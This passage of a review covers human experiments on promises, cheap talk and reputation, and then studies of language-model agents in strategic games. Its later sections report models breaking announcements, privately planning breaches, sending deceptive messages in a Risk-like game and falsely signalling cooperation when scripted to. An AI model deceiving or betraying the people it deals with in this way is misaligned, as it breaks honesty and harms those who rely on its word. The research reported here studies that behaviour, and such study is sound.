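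People can also use a partner's last action to predict what the partner will do next. Duffy and Feltovich (2000), in *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, tested whether announcements or past actions predict better. Their subjects, mostly students in Pittsburgh, played ten rounds of each of three games, with a different opponent every round. In one condition, one member of each pair announced an action before the round. In another, one member saw what the other had done in the previous round. In the control condition, subjects had neither kind of information.

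The games were a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt and *chicken*, in which each player wants to do the opposite of the other. In chicken, each player gets 70 if both cooperate and 40 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 80 and the other gets 50.

Farrell and Rabin's two tests give a prediction for each game. In this stag hunt, "I'll cooperate" passes both because hunting rabbits yields 55 whatever the other player does. In chicken, the promise is self-committing, because believing it leads the listener to defect, and the speaker then gets 50 from cooperating and 40 from defecting. But it isn't self-signaling, because a speaker who means to cooperate would rather the listener did too. In the prisoner's dilemma, it fails both tests. An observed action should be about equally informative in all three games, because the player chose it mainly for its payoff in an earlier round.

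| Game | Tests passed by "I'll cooperate" | Cooperated after announcing it | All messages that proved true | Last actions that players repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | Both | 92% | 89% | 80% |
| Chicken | Self-committing only | 62% | 54% | 67% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Neither | 51% | 63% | 72% |

The accuracy of announcements of cooperation followed the predicted order across the games. Messages overall were more accurate in the prisoner's dilemma than in chicken only because people who announced defection were truthful about 85 per cent of the time. Messages were a better guide than past actions in the stag hunt, but a worse one in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken.

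The outcomes show the same pattern, though less clearly. In the stag hunt, players' choices matched in 51 per cent of control rounds, 67 per cent with observation and 84 per cent with talk. In chicken, only observation raised payoffs significantly above the control condition. In the prisoner's dilemma, talk and observation each raised cooperation from 22 to 40 per cent.

The tests don't explain why talk worked in the prisoner's dilemma, where half of the people who announced cooperation kept their word. Listeners also cooperated half the time after hearing "cooperate" and 60 per cent of the time after seeing a cooperative last action, even though defecting always paid them at least 10 points more. Duffy and Feltovich attribute choices like these to motives other than money. A past action was informative partly because people are consistent. Even when nobody was watching, players who had just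 cooperated did so again 37 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent for those who had just defected.

### When the record shows who lied

A record of actions doesn't show whether someone kept their word, because a person who defected may have said that they would. In a follow-up, *Words, Deeds, and Lies*, Duffy and Feltovich (2006) showed receivers the sender's current message and last action. In a second condition, they also showed what the sender had told the previous receiver, so the current receiver could tell whether the sender had lied.

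Senders became more truthful when receivers could detect lies. The share of true messages rose from 56 to 64 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma and from 73 to 81 per cent in chicken. In the stag hunt it was already 89 per cent and stayed about the same.

The extra information predicted senders' behavior very well. The next table covers senders in the prisoner's dilemma who announced they would cooperate.

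| What the sender said and did last time | Cases | Sender cooperated | Receiver cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced cooperation and cooperated | 179 | 85% | 43% |
| Announced defection but cooperated | 14 | 64% | 50% |
| Announced defection and defected | 53 | 26% | 43% |
| Announced cooperation but defected | 93 | 8% | 17% |

The same message was therefore true 85 per cent of the time when the sender had just kept their word and 8 per cent of the time when the sender had just broken it. Receivers used this information much less than they could have. They cooperated as often with senders who had openly defected as with those who had kept a promise to cooperate, although the open defectors were far less likely to cooperate this time. In a statistical analysis, Duffy and Feltovich could not establish that receivers took the earlier message into account at all.

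Senders cooperated partly to build a reputation. Those in the first row cooperated 85 per cent of the time in rounds 3 to 9 but only 70 per cent in round 10, when no later receiver would see what they did. A purely selfish sender would not have cooperated in that round.

In the prisoner's dilemma, giving receivers both a message and a past action didn't produce more cooperation than giving them only one. The cooperation rate was 40 per cent with either kind of information alone, 35 per cent with both, and 39 per cent when receivers could also check for lies. Duffy and Feltovich attribute this to the possibility that signals contradict each other. Results were at least as good as with a single signal when the message and the record agreed, but no better than with no information when they conflicted.

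Receivers in the prisoner's dilemma also have little use for what they learn, because defecting always gives them a higher payoff. A buyer in the service game, however, needs to predict the seller's choice.

### A trust game in which only the record helped

Bracht and Feltovich (2009), in *Whatever you say, your reputation precedes you*, compared talk and observation in a game with the same one-sided structure as the service game. An investor can keep 2 points, leaving the allocator with nothing, or invest them. If they are invested, the allocator can split the proceeds evenly, 4 each, or keep all 8. Investing earns the investor more on average than keeping the points if the chance of a split is above one half.

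The 240 subjects, mostly students in London and Exeter, first played five rounds of the basic game. In the next ten rounds, investors received a message from the allocator, saw the allocator's most recent choice, or got both or neither. Partners changed every round, and everyone knew which round was last.

| Investor's information | Invested | Allocator split, if trusted | Invested and split |
|---|---|---|---|
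| None | 40% | 41% | 16% |
| Message | 41% | 40% | 16% |
| Last choice | 63% | 82% | 52% |
| Message and last choice | 71% | 88% | 63% |

Messages alone changed nothing, while a record of a single choice tripled the proportion of successful exchanges. Results were slightly better with both, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The message "I'll split" fails both of Farrell and Rabin's tests, just as the seller's promise does. The record gave allocators a reason to split, because the next investor would see what they had done.

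The final rounds support this explanation. With observation, allocators split 80 to 90 per cent of the time for several rounds. Near the end, the rate fell to about the level in the conditions without observation. If the record had only revealed who was generous by nature, those people would have kept splitting.

Backward induction predicts no splitting in any of these rounds. A small doubt about the allocator's motives, like the one in Kreps and colleagues' model, might explain cooperation that lasts until near the end. Bracht and Feltovich didn't set out to test that model.

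The failure of talk here is harder to reconcile with the Santa Barbara results, where B faced a similar temptation. One likely reason is that the allocators chose between two labels on a screen, while Charness and Dufwenberg's subjects wrote whatever they liked. Bracht and Feltovich cite an experiment by Bochet and others in which people contributed more to a common fund after free chat than after exchanging only numbers, and more still after talking face to face. They also cite a 1995 meta-analysis by David Sally, which linked cooperation in prisoner's dilemmas to spoken communication and to promises the experimenter asked for, but not to written messages.

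Repeated play is a less convincing explanation for why some written promises bind and others don't. Vanberg's subjects made promises to eight partners in a row and still kept 73 per cent of them, although the rate fell somewhat over time. No single experiment has varied all these features together, so the comparison can only suggest an explanation.

Other trust games have shown investors more of an allocator's past. Bracht and Feltovich describe a study by Claudia Keser in which investors rated allocators. Showing either the latest rating or all of them increased cooperation, and the full list may have helped more. Showing investors an allocator's whole history increased cooperation in an experiment by Bolton and others, but not in one by Huck and others.

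### How much of the past people can use

Unlike these studies, *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) varied the length of the history step by step, with 368 students at Beijing Normal University. It used the payoffs of the effort game with 5 subtracted from each.

The students played in groups of eight for at least 150 rounds, each time with a random, anonymous partner from the group. The screen showed what the two of them had done in their last K meetings with each other, with K ranging from 0 to 4 across groups. Because players couldn't tell whom they were facing, they could make little use of anything else they remembered. The experiment therefore varied how much of their shared past players could act on by changing the record on the screen, not their memory capacity.

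Cooperation began at about 50 per cent in all conditions and then fell. With K = 0 it kept falling, to about 10 per cent, but in the other groups it recovered and ended above 50 per cent. Remembering a single meeting was therefore enough to raise cooperation substantially, as the theory of trigger strategies allows.

In the second half of the experiment, cooperation was highest at K = 2, at about 60 per cent. The differences from K = 4 and K = 0 are both statistically significant, and the difference from K = 0 is much larger. The evidence that two meetings led to more cooperation than one or three is weaker.

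Between 70 and 80 per cent of the students were conditional cooperators, who mostly cooperated if the partner had done so in more than half of the visible meetings. Ma and colleagues explain the peak by two opposing effects of a longer history on such people. They write the probability that a conditional cooperator will cooperate with another one as

(c/K)^(αK) × (1 − σ^K)

where c is the number of visible meetings in which the partner cooperated. The second factor represents the stability of good relationships. Even after a spotless history, people sometimes defected to gain a point, but they did so less often when they could see more of that history. The first factor represents the weight of bad behaviour. In the data, defections lowered cooperation more than cooperative acts raised it, and the formula makes a given proportion of defections more damaging when the visible history is longer.

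With the fitted values α = 0.097 and σ = 0.30, the formula gives these probabilities:

| K | Partner always cooperated | Partner cooperated half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | – |
| 2 | 91% | 80% |
| 4 | 99% | 76% |

Showing players two past meetings instead of one makes good relationships much more stable. Showing four instead of two adds little stability and makes people slightly less forgiving. Pairs with a longer visible history were also slower to recover. After nothing but mutual defection, players were more likely to try cooperating again if they could see one past meeting than if they could see two, three or four. Most pairs ended up either cooperating consistently or defecting consistently, so a small change in forgiveness could affect which outcome they reached.

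The formula fits the observed cooperation rates well, but Ma and colleagues chose its two parameters to fit those same rates, so the fit isn't an independent test. They also speculate that human working memory may have stayed small because limited memory helps people cooperate. An on-screen experiment with students can provide little evidence about that.

Outside such a design, people have to rely on their own memories, which are unreliable in a different way. Zajkowski, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *A neurocognitive mechanism for increased cooperation during group formation*, studied 83 people in Japan who played a prisoner's dilemma with up to five partners in turn. New partners joined from time to time, and either side could sometimes end the relationship. Participants had no summary of past play and had to recognize each partner's face and remember what that partner had done. They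 believed the partners were other people in the session, but all were computer programs.

Participants cooperated more as the group grew, although a larger group gave them more to remember and longer gaps between meetings with the same partner. Zajkowski and colleagues fitted models of decision-making to the choices and found that group size had no direct effect on them. When participants were confident that they remembered a partner's last move, they tended to copy it. When they weren't, they relied more on their general inclination to be kind, which for most meant cooperating.

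Forgetting made people more cooperative in Japan, whereas cooperation collapsed in Beijing when K was 0. The two results are compatible because defection had different consequences. In Beijing, no player could respond to how a particular partner had treated them, so defection went unpunished. In Japan, the programs tracked participants' behavior and tended to respond to defection by defecting or leaving, so a participant who forgot what a partner had done still had a reason to treat that partner well.

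## Whether language models do what they announce

People in the experiments above often kept their promises even when doing so lowered their earnings. Researchers have since run similar tests on language-model agents. In some tests the agents wrote their own announcements, and in others the experimenters wrote them.

### Announcements that the models did not write

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, six one-shot games for three to five players. The prompt gave the rules, what the model had "publicly announced" and what the other players had announced, then asked for the model's actual choice with brief reasoning. The model had not actually announced anything, and there were no other players. The experimenters used every possible combination of announcements, so all nine models faced the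 same situations.

| Game | Choice | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer's dilemma | Volunteer or not | A volunteer gets 0. The others get 1 if anyone volunteers and −5 if nobody does. |
| Diner's dilemma | Cheap or expensive dish | Everyone enjoys their own dish and pays an equal share of the bill. |
| El Farol bar | Go or stay home | Going is worth 10 if fewer than half go and −5 otherwise. Staying home is worth 0. |
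| Tragedy of the commons | Catch 0 to 5 fish | Players keep their catch, but all get 0 if the total exceeds three fish per player. |
| Public goods | Contribute 0 to 5 tokens | The pool grows by half and everyone gets an equal share. Players keep what they don't contribute. |
| Weakest link | Effort from 0 to 5 | Each player gets three times the lowest effort in the group, minus twice their own. |

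The public goods game and the diner's dilemma are larger versions of the effort game. With five players, each token contributed to the pool gives every player 0.3, including the contributor. The contributor loses 0.7 while the group gains, so contributing nothing is the dominant strategy.

On average, the models' actions differed from their announcements in 56.6 per cent of scenarios. The rate ranged from 29 per cent for Qwen3-30B to 68 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash, and hardly changed with the number of players.

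Shi and colleagues sort these breaches by whether they raise the agent's own payoff and whether they help or harm the group, assuming everyone else does what they announced. Suppose three players share the lake, which can support a total catch of 9 fish. One has announced a catch of 2 and the others 4 each. If they all catch what they announced, the total is 10 and everyone gets nothing. If the first player catches 1 instead, the lake survives and that player gets 1, which makes the breach "win-win". Catching none would also save the lake but gain the player nothing, so this breach is "altruistic".

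| Type of breach | Agent's own payoff | Group's welfare | How often models made such a breach when they could |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Rises | Rises or stays the same | 72.9% |
| Selfish | Rises | Falls | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | Falls or stays the same | Rises | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | Falls or stays the same | Falls or stays the same | 19.3% |

A breach can count as "win-win" even if the group gains nothing. A player who announces a catch of 0 fish and takes 5 falls into this category as long as the lake survives. So does a volunteer who backs out after someone else has offered. Selfish breaches were concentrated in the public goods game and the diner's dilemma, where every profitable breach hurts the group. GPT-5 chose the expensive dish in every scenario where it had announced the cheap one.

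Another model, GPT-5.1, read the reasoning behind 20,428 breaches and scored how far each explanation acknowledged the broken announcement. Half of the explanations never mentioned the announcement, and another 4 per cent mentioned it without acknowledging the change. About 30 per cent used neutral language such as "reconsidering". Only 16 per cent mentioned lying or betrayal, or reasoned strategically about the announcement, for example by noting that others might break theirs too.

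Shi and colleagues conclude that most breaches look like "unreflective payoff optimization" rather than deliberate deception. This fits GPT-5-mini, whose explanations left out the announcement in 83 per cent of its breaches, much better than Qwen3-235B, whose explanations left it out in only 19 per cent. An explanation that omits the announcement is weak evidence that the announcement played no part in the choice, because the prompt asked for brief reasoning and some providers filter the reasoning that users can see.

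### What an assigned announcement can show

An agent that ignores its own announcement is a useful benchmark for the 56.6 per cent. Such an agent would breach half the time in a game with two options and five times in six in a game with six, because the experimenters assigned each announcement equally often. The average over the three games of each kind is 66.7 per cent. GPT-5-mini breached at exactly this rate at every group size, so it seems to have treated the announcement as irrelevant.

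The announcement had some effect on what other models did. In the public goods game, a model that ignored the announcement would have a breach rate of 83 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 breached in 42 to 49 per cent of scenarios and Qwen3-30B in none.

The models did not choose their announcements, so these figures can't show whether a model would make a promise it didn't intend to keep. Even an agent that always announced what it meant to do would have broken its commitment here whenever the experimenters gave it a senseless announcement, such as 2 fish when the others had already announced 8 and the limit was 9. Shi and colleagues argue that models that depart from assigned commitments would probably depart from their own as well. But a model that writes its own announcement can choose one it will want to carry out.

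The experiment does show how far a bare record of a promise constrains a model. Like the forgetful seller who reads "You promised me a discount", the models couldn't check whether they had made the promise. Their only evidence was the prompt, whereas Vanberg's switched dictators knew that somebody else had made the promise.

The instructions also gave the models a reason to break their announcements. The rules of every game ended with "Your goal is to maximize your final payout", and nothing in the prompt suggested that a model should do what it had announced. People in the promise experiments, by contrast, could decide for themselves how much they cared about the money.

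### Plans, announcements and actions over ten rounds

In a follow-up study, *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had the models write their own announcements. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick played the same six games in groups of five for ten rounds. Each round, every agent first wrote a private plan for what it would do and say. The agents then made their announcements in a fixed order, each seeing the earlier ones, and chose their actions in private.

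After each round, the agents saw everyone's announcements, actions and payoffs. Each then wrote a short assessment of every other player, with a trust score from 1 to 5. These notes went into the text for the next round's planning, so they served as the agents' persistent memory.

The table shows how often agents broke their announcements when all five used the same model. The figure in brackets is the share of those breaches in which the agent's private plan already differed from its announcement.

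| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | 97% (100%) | 27% (98%) | 98% (100%) |
| El Farol bar | 49% (32%) | 37% (74%) | 99% (100%) |
| Tragedy of the commons | 74% (54%) | 54% (89%) | 10% (28%) |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 29% (4%) | 62% (44%) | 66% (87%) |
| Public goods | 26% (92%) | 20% (92%) | 88% (95%) |
| Weakest link | 15% (76%) | 0% (–) | 25% (75%) |

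Each model's honesty varied with the game. Claude's breach rate ranged from 0 to 61.9 per cent, and Llama's from 10.2 to 98.6 per cent. Farrell and Rabin's tests explain part of this variation. GPT and Claude broke the fewest announcements in the weakest-link game, where nobody gains by making others expect more effort than they will get.

Across all the games, the models planned about 79 per cent of their breaches in advance. The main exception was GPT in the volunteer's dilemma, where it usually announced the action it had planned and then chose a different one. This is understandable because the best choice in that game depends on whether another player has offered to volunteer.

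The high share of planned breaches seems to contradict the first study, in which most breaches looked unreflective. Different prompts could explain much of the discrepancy. Unlike the first study, the sequel asked each agent in a single message what it would do and what it would say, which suggests that the two can differ, and later reminded the agent that its choice was private. Shi and colleagues also caution that a written plan may not reflect the process that produces the choice.

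As the trust notes accumulated, breach rates followed four patterns. Some stayed high throughout. GPT's never fell below 90 per cent in the diner's dilemma, and Llama's never fell below 95 per cent in the El Farol game. Others dropped quickly, such as Claude's in the diner's dilemma, which fell from 100 per cent in the first round to 6 per cent in the second and then stayed between 12 and 28 per cent. Some declined gradually, such as Claude's in the tragedy of the commons, which fell from 95 to 41 per cent over the ten rounds. Only GPT's rate in the volunteer's dilemma rose, from 10 per cent to between 31 and 38 per cent from the fourth round on.

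Agents that became more honest did not necessarily become more cooperative. In the diner's dilemma, the Claude agents ordered the expensive dish throughout and changed only what they announced. They earned an average of 2.00 in nearly every round, which is what everyone gets when all five order that dish. In the public goods game, GPT's breach rate fell from 97 to 5 per cent, but its average payoff settled near 5, the payoff when nobody contributes. Claude did better in that game, with its breach rate falling from 100 to 8 per cent and its average payoff rising from 5.00 to 6.07, out of a possible 7.50.

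### Why a breach rate does not measure exploitation

In the diner's dilemma, the expensive dish gives 10 points of enjoyment and costs 8, while the cheap one gives 5 and costs 2. When five diners split the bill equally, one who orders the expensive dish instead of the cheap one gains 5 points of enjoyment but adds 1.2 to everyone's share. That diner ends up 3.8 points better off, and each of the others ends up 1.2 points worse off. The diners get 3 points each if they all order the cheap dish, but only 2 each if they all order the expensive one.

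GPT and Llama agents both broke nearly all their announcements in this game, but in opposite directions. The GPT agents announced the cheap dish, ordered the expensive one and got 2.00 each. The Llama agents announced the expensive dish, ordered the cheap one and averaged 2.99, close to the highest average the group could get. The Llama agents still gave each other an average trust score of 1.07, where 1 means a player who "will definitely defect/lie". These scores reflected the mismatch between words and actions, even though everyone benefited from it.

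The GPT agents did not exploit each other either, because they all did the same thing and got the same payoff. A false announcement exploits a listener only if the listener acts on it and loses as a result, so detecting exploitation requires checking how listeners responded and what they earned.

Shi and colleagues compared earnings in groups that mixed two models. A single Llama agent with four GPT agents averaged 0.82 per round in the diner's dilemma, while the GPT agents averaged 2.37. With four Claude agents, Llama averaged 0.02 and the Claude agents 2.62. The gaps appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten. Llama earned even less when it announced last, after seeing the other agents' announcements.

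The proposed explanation is that Llama treats announcements as a way to coordinate, so it orders the cheap dish when the others say they will, while GPT and Claude treat announcements as cheap talk and order the expensive dish anyway.

This fits the GPT groups, where the results table records deception by the GPT agents in 79 per cent of cases, but not the Claude groups. The payoffs there imply that the Claude agents almost always ordered the expensive dish and that Llama ordered the cheap one about half the time. But the Claude agents' deception rate was only 14 per cent, the lowest of any group, so they must usually have announced the expensive dish. Llama still lost more to them than to any other agents.

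The gap also depended on the make-up of the group. When two Llama agents played with three GPT agents, the Llama agents averaged 4.38 and the GPT agents 1.53. So the pairing of models doesn't determine which one does better.

A payoff gap can also arise without exploitation. In the El Farol game, a single Claude agent with four Llama agents averaged 7.40 per round, while the Llama agents averaged 0.04. The Llama agents almost always stayed at home, which is worth 0 whatever the others do, so Claude did not lower their payoffs by going to the nearly empty bar.

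### How talk still changes play

Announcements can affect what agents do even when the agents often don't follow through. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) ran 19,200 ten-round games between pairs of small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The games were a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt, a version of chicken and a game in which cooperation is dominant. Half of the pairs exchanged one-sentence messages before each round.

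Lorè and colleagues compared agents' play with and without messages across 96 combinations of model, game and cover story. Agents changed their action from one round to the next 63.8 per cent of the time without messages and 18.9 per cent of the time with them. Messages made play steadier in 71 combinations and less steady in 5, with no clear effect in the other 20. Agents that could exchange messages also cooperated more, and their average payoffs rose by 0.4 to 1.0 points per round on a scale from 0 to 5.

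This experiment measured steadiness, so it doesn't show whether the agents kept their promises. Two of the four models account for most of the drop, and they behaved oddly without messages. Qwen 2.5 7B changed its action after every round in 91.5 per cent of cases, even when cooperation was dominant. Almost any extra text might disrupt this pattern.

To check this, the researchers replaced the partner's latest message with unrelated text and recalculated the probability of each action. Compared with no message, the real message lowered Qwen's expected switching by 12.9 percentage points, and the unrelated text lowered it by 7.4. For Falcon 3 7B, unrelated text lowered it as much as a real message did. But when the same unrelated text appeared as a message from the partner, it made all four models less steady. The models therefore responded both to the presence of text and to what the partner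 seemed to be saying.

If agents rely on messages, a dishonest sender can mislead them. El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, tested this in a stag hunt for four models. Each gets 10 if all four hunt stag. A player who hunts hare gets 3, and one who hunts stag gets 0 unless all the others do too. So hunting stag is the better choice only if there is a more than 30 per cent chance that all three others will do the same. El Mir et al. report that in an earlier experiment with this game, letting each agent broadcast a single word raised cooperation from 0 to 96.7 per cent.

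El Mir and colleagues instructed one agent to broadcast "stag" and then hunt hare in all five rounds. The other three agents hunted stag 98 per cent of the time in the first round and 43 per cent in the second, after the history showed the first round's results. Because the false signals were scripted, the experiment tests how models respond to them, not whether models would send them unprompted.

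With one permanent defector in the group, hunting stag always scores 0. Mixtral and DeepSeek-V3 usually switched to hare for good after the first betrayal and averaged 2.42 per round. Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B usually went back to hunting stag at least once and averaged 0.45. All four had the complete record in their text, but some, like Duffy and Feltovich's receivers, made little use of it.

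Agents' knowledge of the channel also mattered. In another condition, with no false signaller, each agent saw messages from only two of the other three players. All four hunted stag in 5 per cent of rounds when the prompt mentioned this limit, and in every round when it didn't. El Mir and colleagues think that knowing there are messages they can't see makes agents more cautious. This is plausible, but the prompt that omitted the limit also omitted the number of players, which could have contributed to the difference.

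### People who talk with GPT-5.2

A model's words can also change what people do. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) recruited 234 participants at two British universities to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. 180 of them played against GPT-5.2, knowing that their partner was a chatbot, and the other 54 played against each other. Each player got 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 37 and the other player got nothing. After each round, the game continued with probability 0.8, and each participant played seven such games.

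| Partner and communication | Rounds in which the participant cooperated |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no chat | 49% |
| GPT-5.2, chat before the first round of each game | 84% |
| GPT-5.2, chat before every round | 85% |

One conversation was enough, partly because of the payoffs. A trigger strategy can sustain cooperation here whenever the continuation probability is at least 0.35. As in the effort game, repetition turns the dilemma into a stag hunt. At a continuation probability of 0.8, the trigger strategy is better than always defecting if the partner has more than a 27 per cent chance of following it too, so a participant mainly needs some assurance that the partner will do so.

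The assurance was accurate. GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of at least about 90 per cent of games, whether or not the participant could talk to it, so the chat changed the participants' behaviour far more than the model's. Anwar and Georgalos estimate that 40 per cent of participants always defected without chat and almost none did with it. The condition without chat took place at a different university from the two with chat, which may explain some of the gap of 35 percentage points but probably not all of it.

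Participants almost always kept their promises to cooperate, but when a partner defected, they carried out their threats to punish only about half the time. The temptation to renegotiate after a breach may explain the difference. GPT-5.2 rarely defected first, but once its partner did, it punished for longer than people did.

When chat was available before every round, people cooperated about 8 percentage points more with GPT-5.2 than with another person. The difference was borderline statistically significant overall and no longer clear in the last three games. People also seemed to use different strategies, most often unconditional cooperation against GPT-5.2 and tit-for-tat against a person. Partners cooperated so often that the data can't separate these strategies cleanly.

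The model that broke 97 per cent of its announcements in the diner's dilemma was thus a reliable partner here. The two experiments differ in number of players, payoffs, kind of partner and form of conversation, so comparing them can't show which of these changed the model's behaviour.

### Deals in a longer game

All the results above come from games that researchers constructed, with the payoffs stated in the instructions. None of the announcements concerned a real job, sale or customer, although many of these models are commercial products. The most recent models in these experiments date from early 2026, so the rates may not hold for later ones.

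*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied promises in a more complicated but still constructed setting, a game resembling *Risk*. Four players fight over 12 territories, and each has a secret objective to control two particular regions. The first to do so wins. Players see only the territories they hold or border. Once per turn, a player can open a private conversation with an opponent and make a deal, such as not to attack each other or to send troops, but nothing enforces these deals.

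Forty people played 82 games, each against three agents drawn from six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers then ran games from the same starting positions with only models playing.

| | People | Agents from the whole pool | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |
| Negotiations with a deceptive message | – | 20.2% | 31.2% |
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |

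The agents kept most of their non-binding deals. The difference between their overall rate and people's could easily be due to chance, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was clearly more reliable than people. It also sent deceptive messages more often than the other agents did. This is possible because a player can deceive an ally by hiding a conflicting objective and still keep every agreement. The researchers inferred deception from the agents' private reasoning, so they have no comparable figure for people.

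In a larger set of starting positions, agents that couldn't negotiate won 12.3 per cent of their games, compared with 22.2 per cent for ordinary agents, so non-binding talk was valuable here. When O'Neill and colleagues told agents to deal with only one opponent, the share of agreements they kept rose from 70.6 to 77.0 per cent. The theory of repeated games predicts an increase, since a player with one ally has more to lose by betraying them, but the instruction may also have encouraged loyalty.

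A different instruction, to use deception when necessary, raised the share of negotiations containing a deceptive message from 21.1 to 83.0 per cent. The share of agreements kept fell only from 70.6 to 62.2 per cent, so most of the added deception did not involve breaking agreements. These agents won 32.7 per cent of their games, about 1.5 times as many as before. The rules of the game help make deception profitable, because a betrayal that completes a player's objective ends the game before anyone can punish it.

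## How the length of the visible history changes what language models do

The experimenters decided how much of the past the agents in these games could see by including it in their prompts. In a commercial product, the developer mostly decides this, though the user sometimes decides part of it. These decisions determine which earlier promises a model can see and who could have altered them.

### Where a deployed model gets its past

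OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a guide for developers, calls each request to a model "independent and stateless", so the developer has to resend the earlier turns with each new message. In the guide's example, a knock-knock joke, the developer writes out the past conversation by hand, including the model's side. A developer could use the same method to insert a promise the model never made or leave out one it did.

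OpenAI can also store a conversation and place it before each new input, according to documentation quoted in *New*, a post on the company's developer forum. Developers can change a stored conversation with commands that add or delete single items.

Agents that work over many sessions often keep notes. With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, Claude can create, update and delete files of notes and read them in later conversations. Claude requests these changes, but the developer's application carries them out, and the developer controls the storage. In Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, several agents can share one store, and some may have read-only access. A log shows which agent and session each memory came from, and developers can restore an earlier version or remove content from the history.

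People with a paid Claude plan can ask the model to search their past chats, and it receives only what the search finds. Anthropic also lets users review and edit what the service has saved.

| Source of the past | Earlier promises the model can see | Who can change the record |
|---|---|---|
| Current conversation | Those in the turns sent with the request | The developer |
| Summary of earlier turns | Those the summary mentions | The developer |
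| Saved notes | Those in the notes it reads | The model, the developer and any other agent with write access |
| Search of past chats | Those in the passages the search returns | The user, for what the service lets them edit |
| Fresh request with none of these | None | Nobody, as there is no record |

None of these arrangements automatically gives the other party a copy, so a buyer still needs a signed record of their own.

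### Early evidence from GPT-4 and Llama 2

Even a model that can see the whole history may keep defecting after its partner defects only once. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had GPT-4 play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and defected in all the others. It still rarely returned to cooperation when the researchers reordered or renamed the options or changed the units of the payoffs.

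GPT-4's refusal to forgive the program looks like a grudge, but it also earned more points. Mutual cooperation gave each player 8 points and a lone defector got 10, so GPT-4 earned 90 points, compared with the 72 it would have earned by forgiving the program at once. GPT-4 had also been told which round was the last. When Akata and colleagues added a sentence saying that the other player could make mistakes, GPT-4 started cooperating again in response to the same record.

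Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, ran longer games and varied how much of the history they included in the prompt. Llama 2 played 100 rounds against an opponent that always defected. When the prompt included only the last ten rounds, Llama 2 stopped cooperating within about ten rounds and never resumed. With the full history, it also stopped at first, but it gradually resumed and was cooperating fully after round 50, although this earned it the lowest payoff in the game. Fontana and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 is biased toward positive-sounding options and has trouble extracting useful information from long prompts. The length of the included history did not affect how much Llama 3 or GPT-3.5 cooperated.

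### Seven models with up to 80 rounds in view

A longer history made Llama 2 too forgiving. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a longer history more often has the opposite effect when models play against copies of themselves. Their agents played for up to 500 rounds and, depending on the setting, could see the last 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds. The researchers told the agents that there was a 99 per cent chance of another round, and asked them to maximise their long-run payoff and reason in writing before choosing. They tested seven open models in four games, running each setting three times.

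The prisoner's dilemma was the effort game with payoffs on a different scale. Each player got 200 if both cooperated and 100 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 300 and the other got 0. The trust game resembled the service game in that one player always gained by defecting, while the other did best by matching that player's choice.

The public goods game was a smaller version of the one in Shi and colleagues' experiments. It had three players, who each had one point to contribute. In the *traveler's dilemma*, two players each claimed 2, 3, 4 or 5 points. If the claims matched, both got that amount. Otherwise both got the lower claim, with 2 points added for the player who made it and 2 subtracted for the other. Only a claim of 5 counted as cooperation.

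The table shows how often the agents cooperated in some of the 28 pairings of model and game.

| Model and game | 0 rounds visible | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47% | 99% | 92% | 36% | 23% | 17% | 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prisoner's dilemma | 42% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 3% | 83% | 93% | 99% | 58% | 15% | 7% |
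| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods | 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, trust game | 0% | 100% | 51% | 47% | 33% | 46% | 7% |
| Gemma-3-12B, public goods | 8% | 0% | 74% | 75% | 75% | 63% | 53% |
| Mistral-7B, trust game | 15% | 22% | 38% | 40% | 39% | 38% | 35% |

Liu and colleagues found that cooperation was mostly low when agents could see no history and usually highest when they could see between one and five rounds. In 18 of the 28 pairings of model and game, cooperation fell as the visible history grew longer. The size of the fall varied widely among those 18. GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 92.1 per cent at two rounds to 20.6 per cent at 80, while Mistral-7B's in the trust game fell by only three points.

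The other ten pairings stayed above 90 per cent at every length from two rounds up, but no model did so in all four games. Five of the ten were in the prisoner's dilemma, where only GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral-7B declined. The rest were Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in the public goods game, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-4-Scout-17B in the traveler's dilemma, and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in the trust game.

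### Why the folk theorem does not settle the matter

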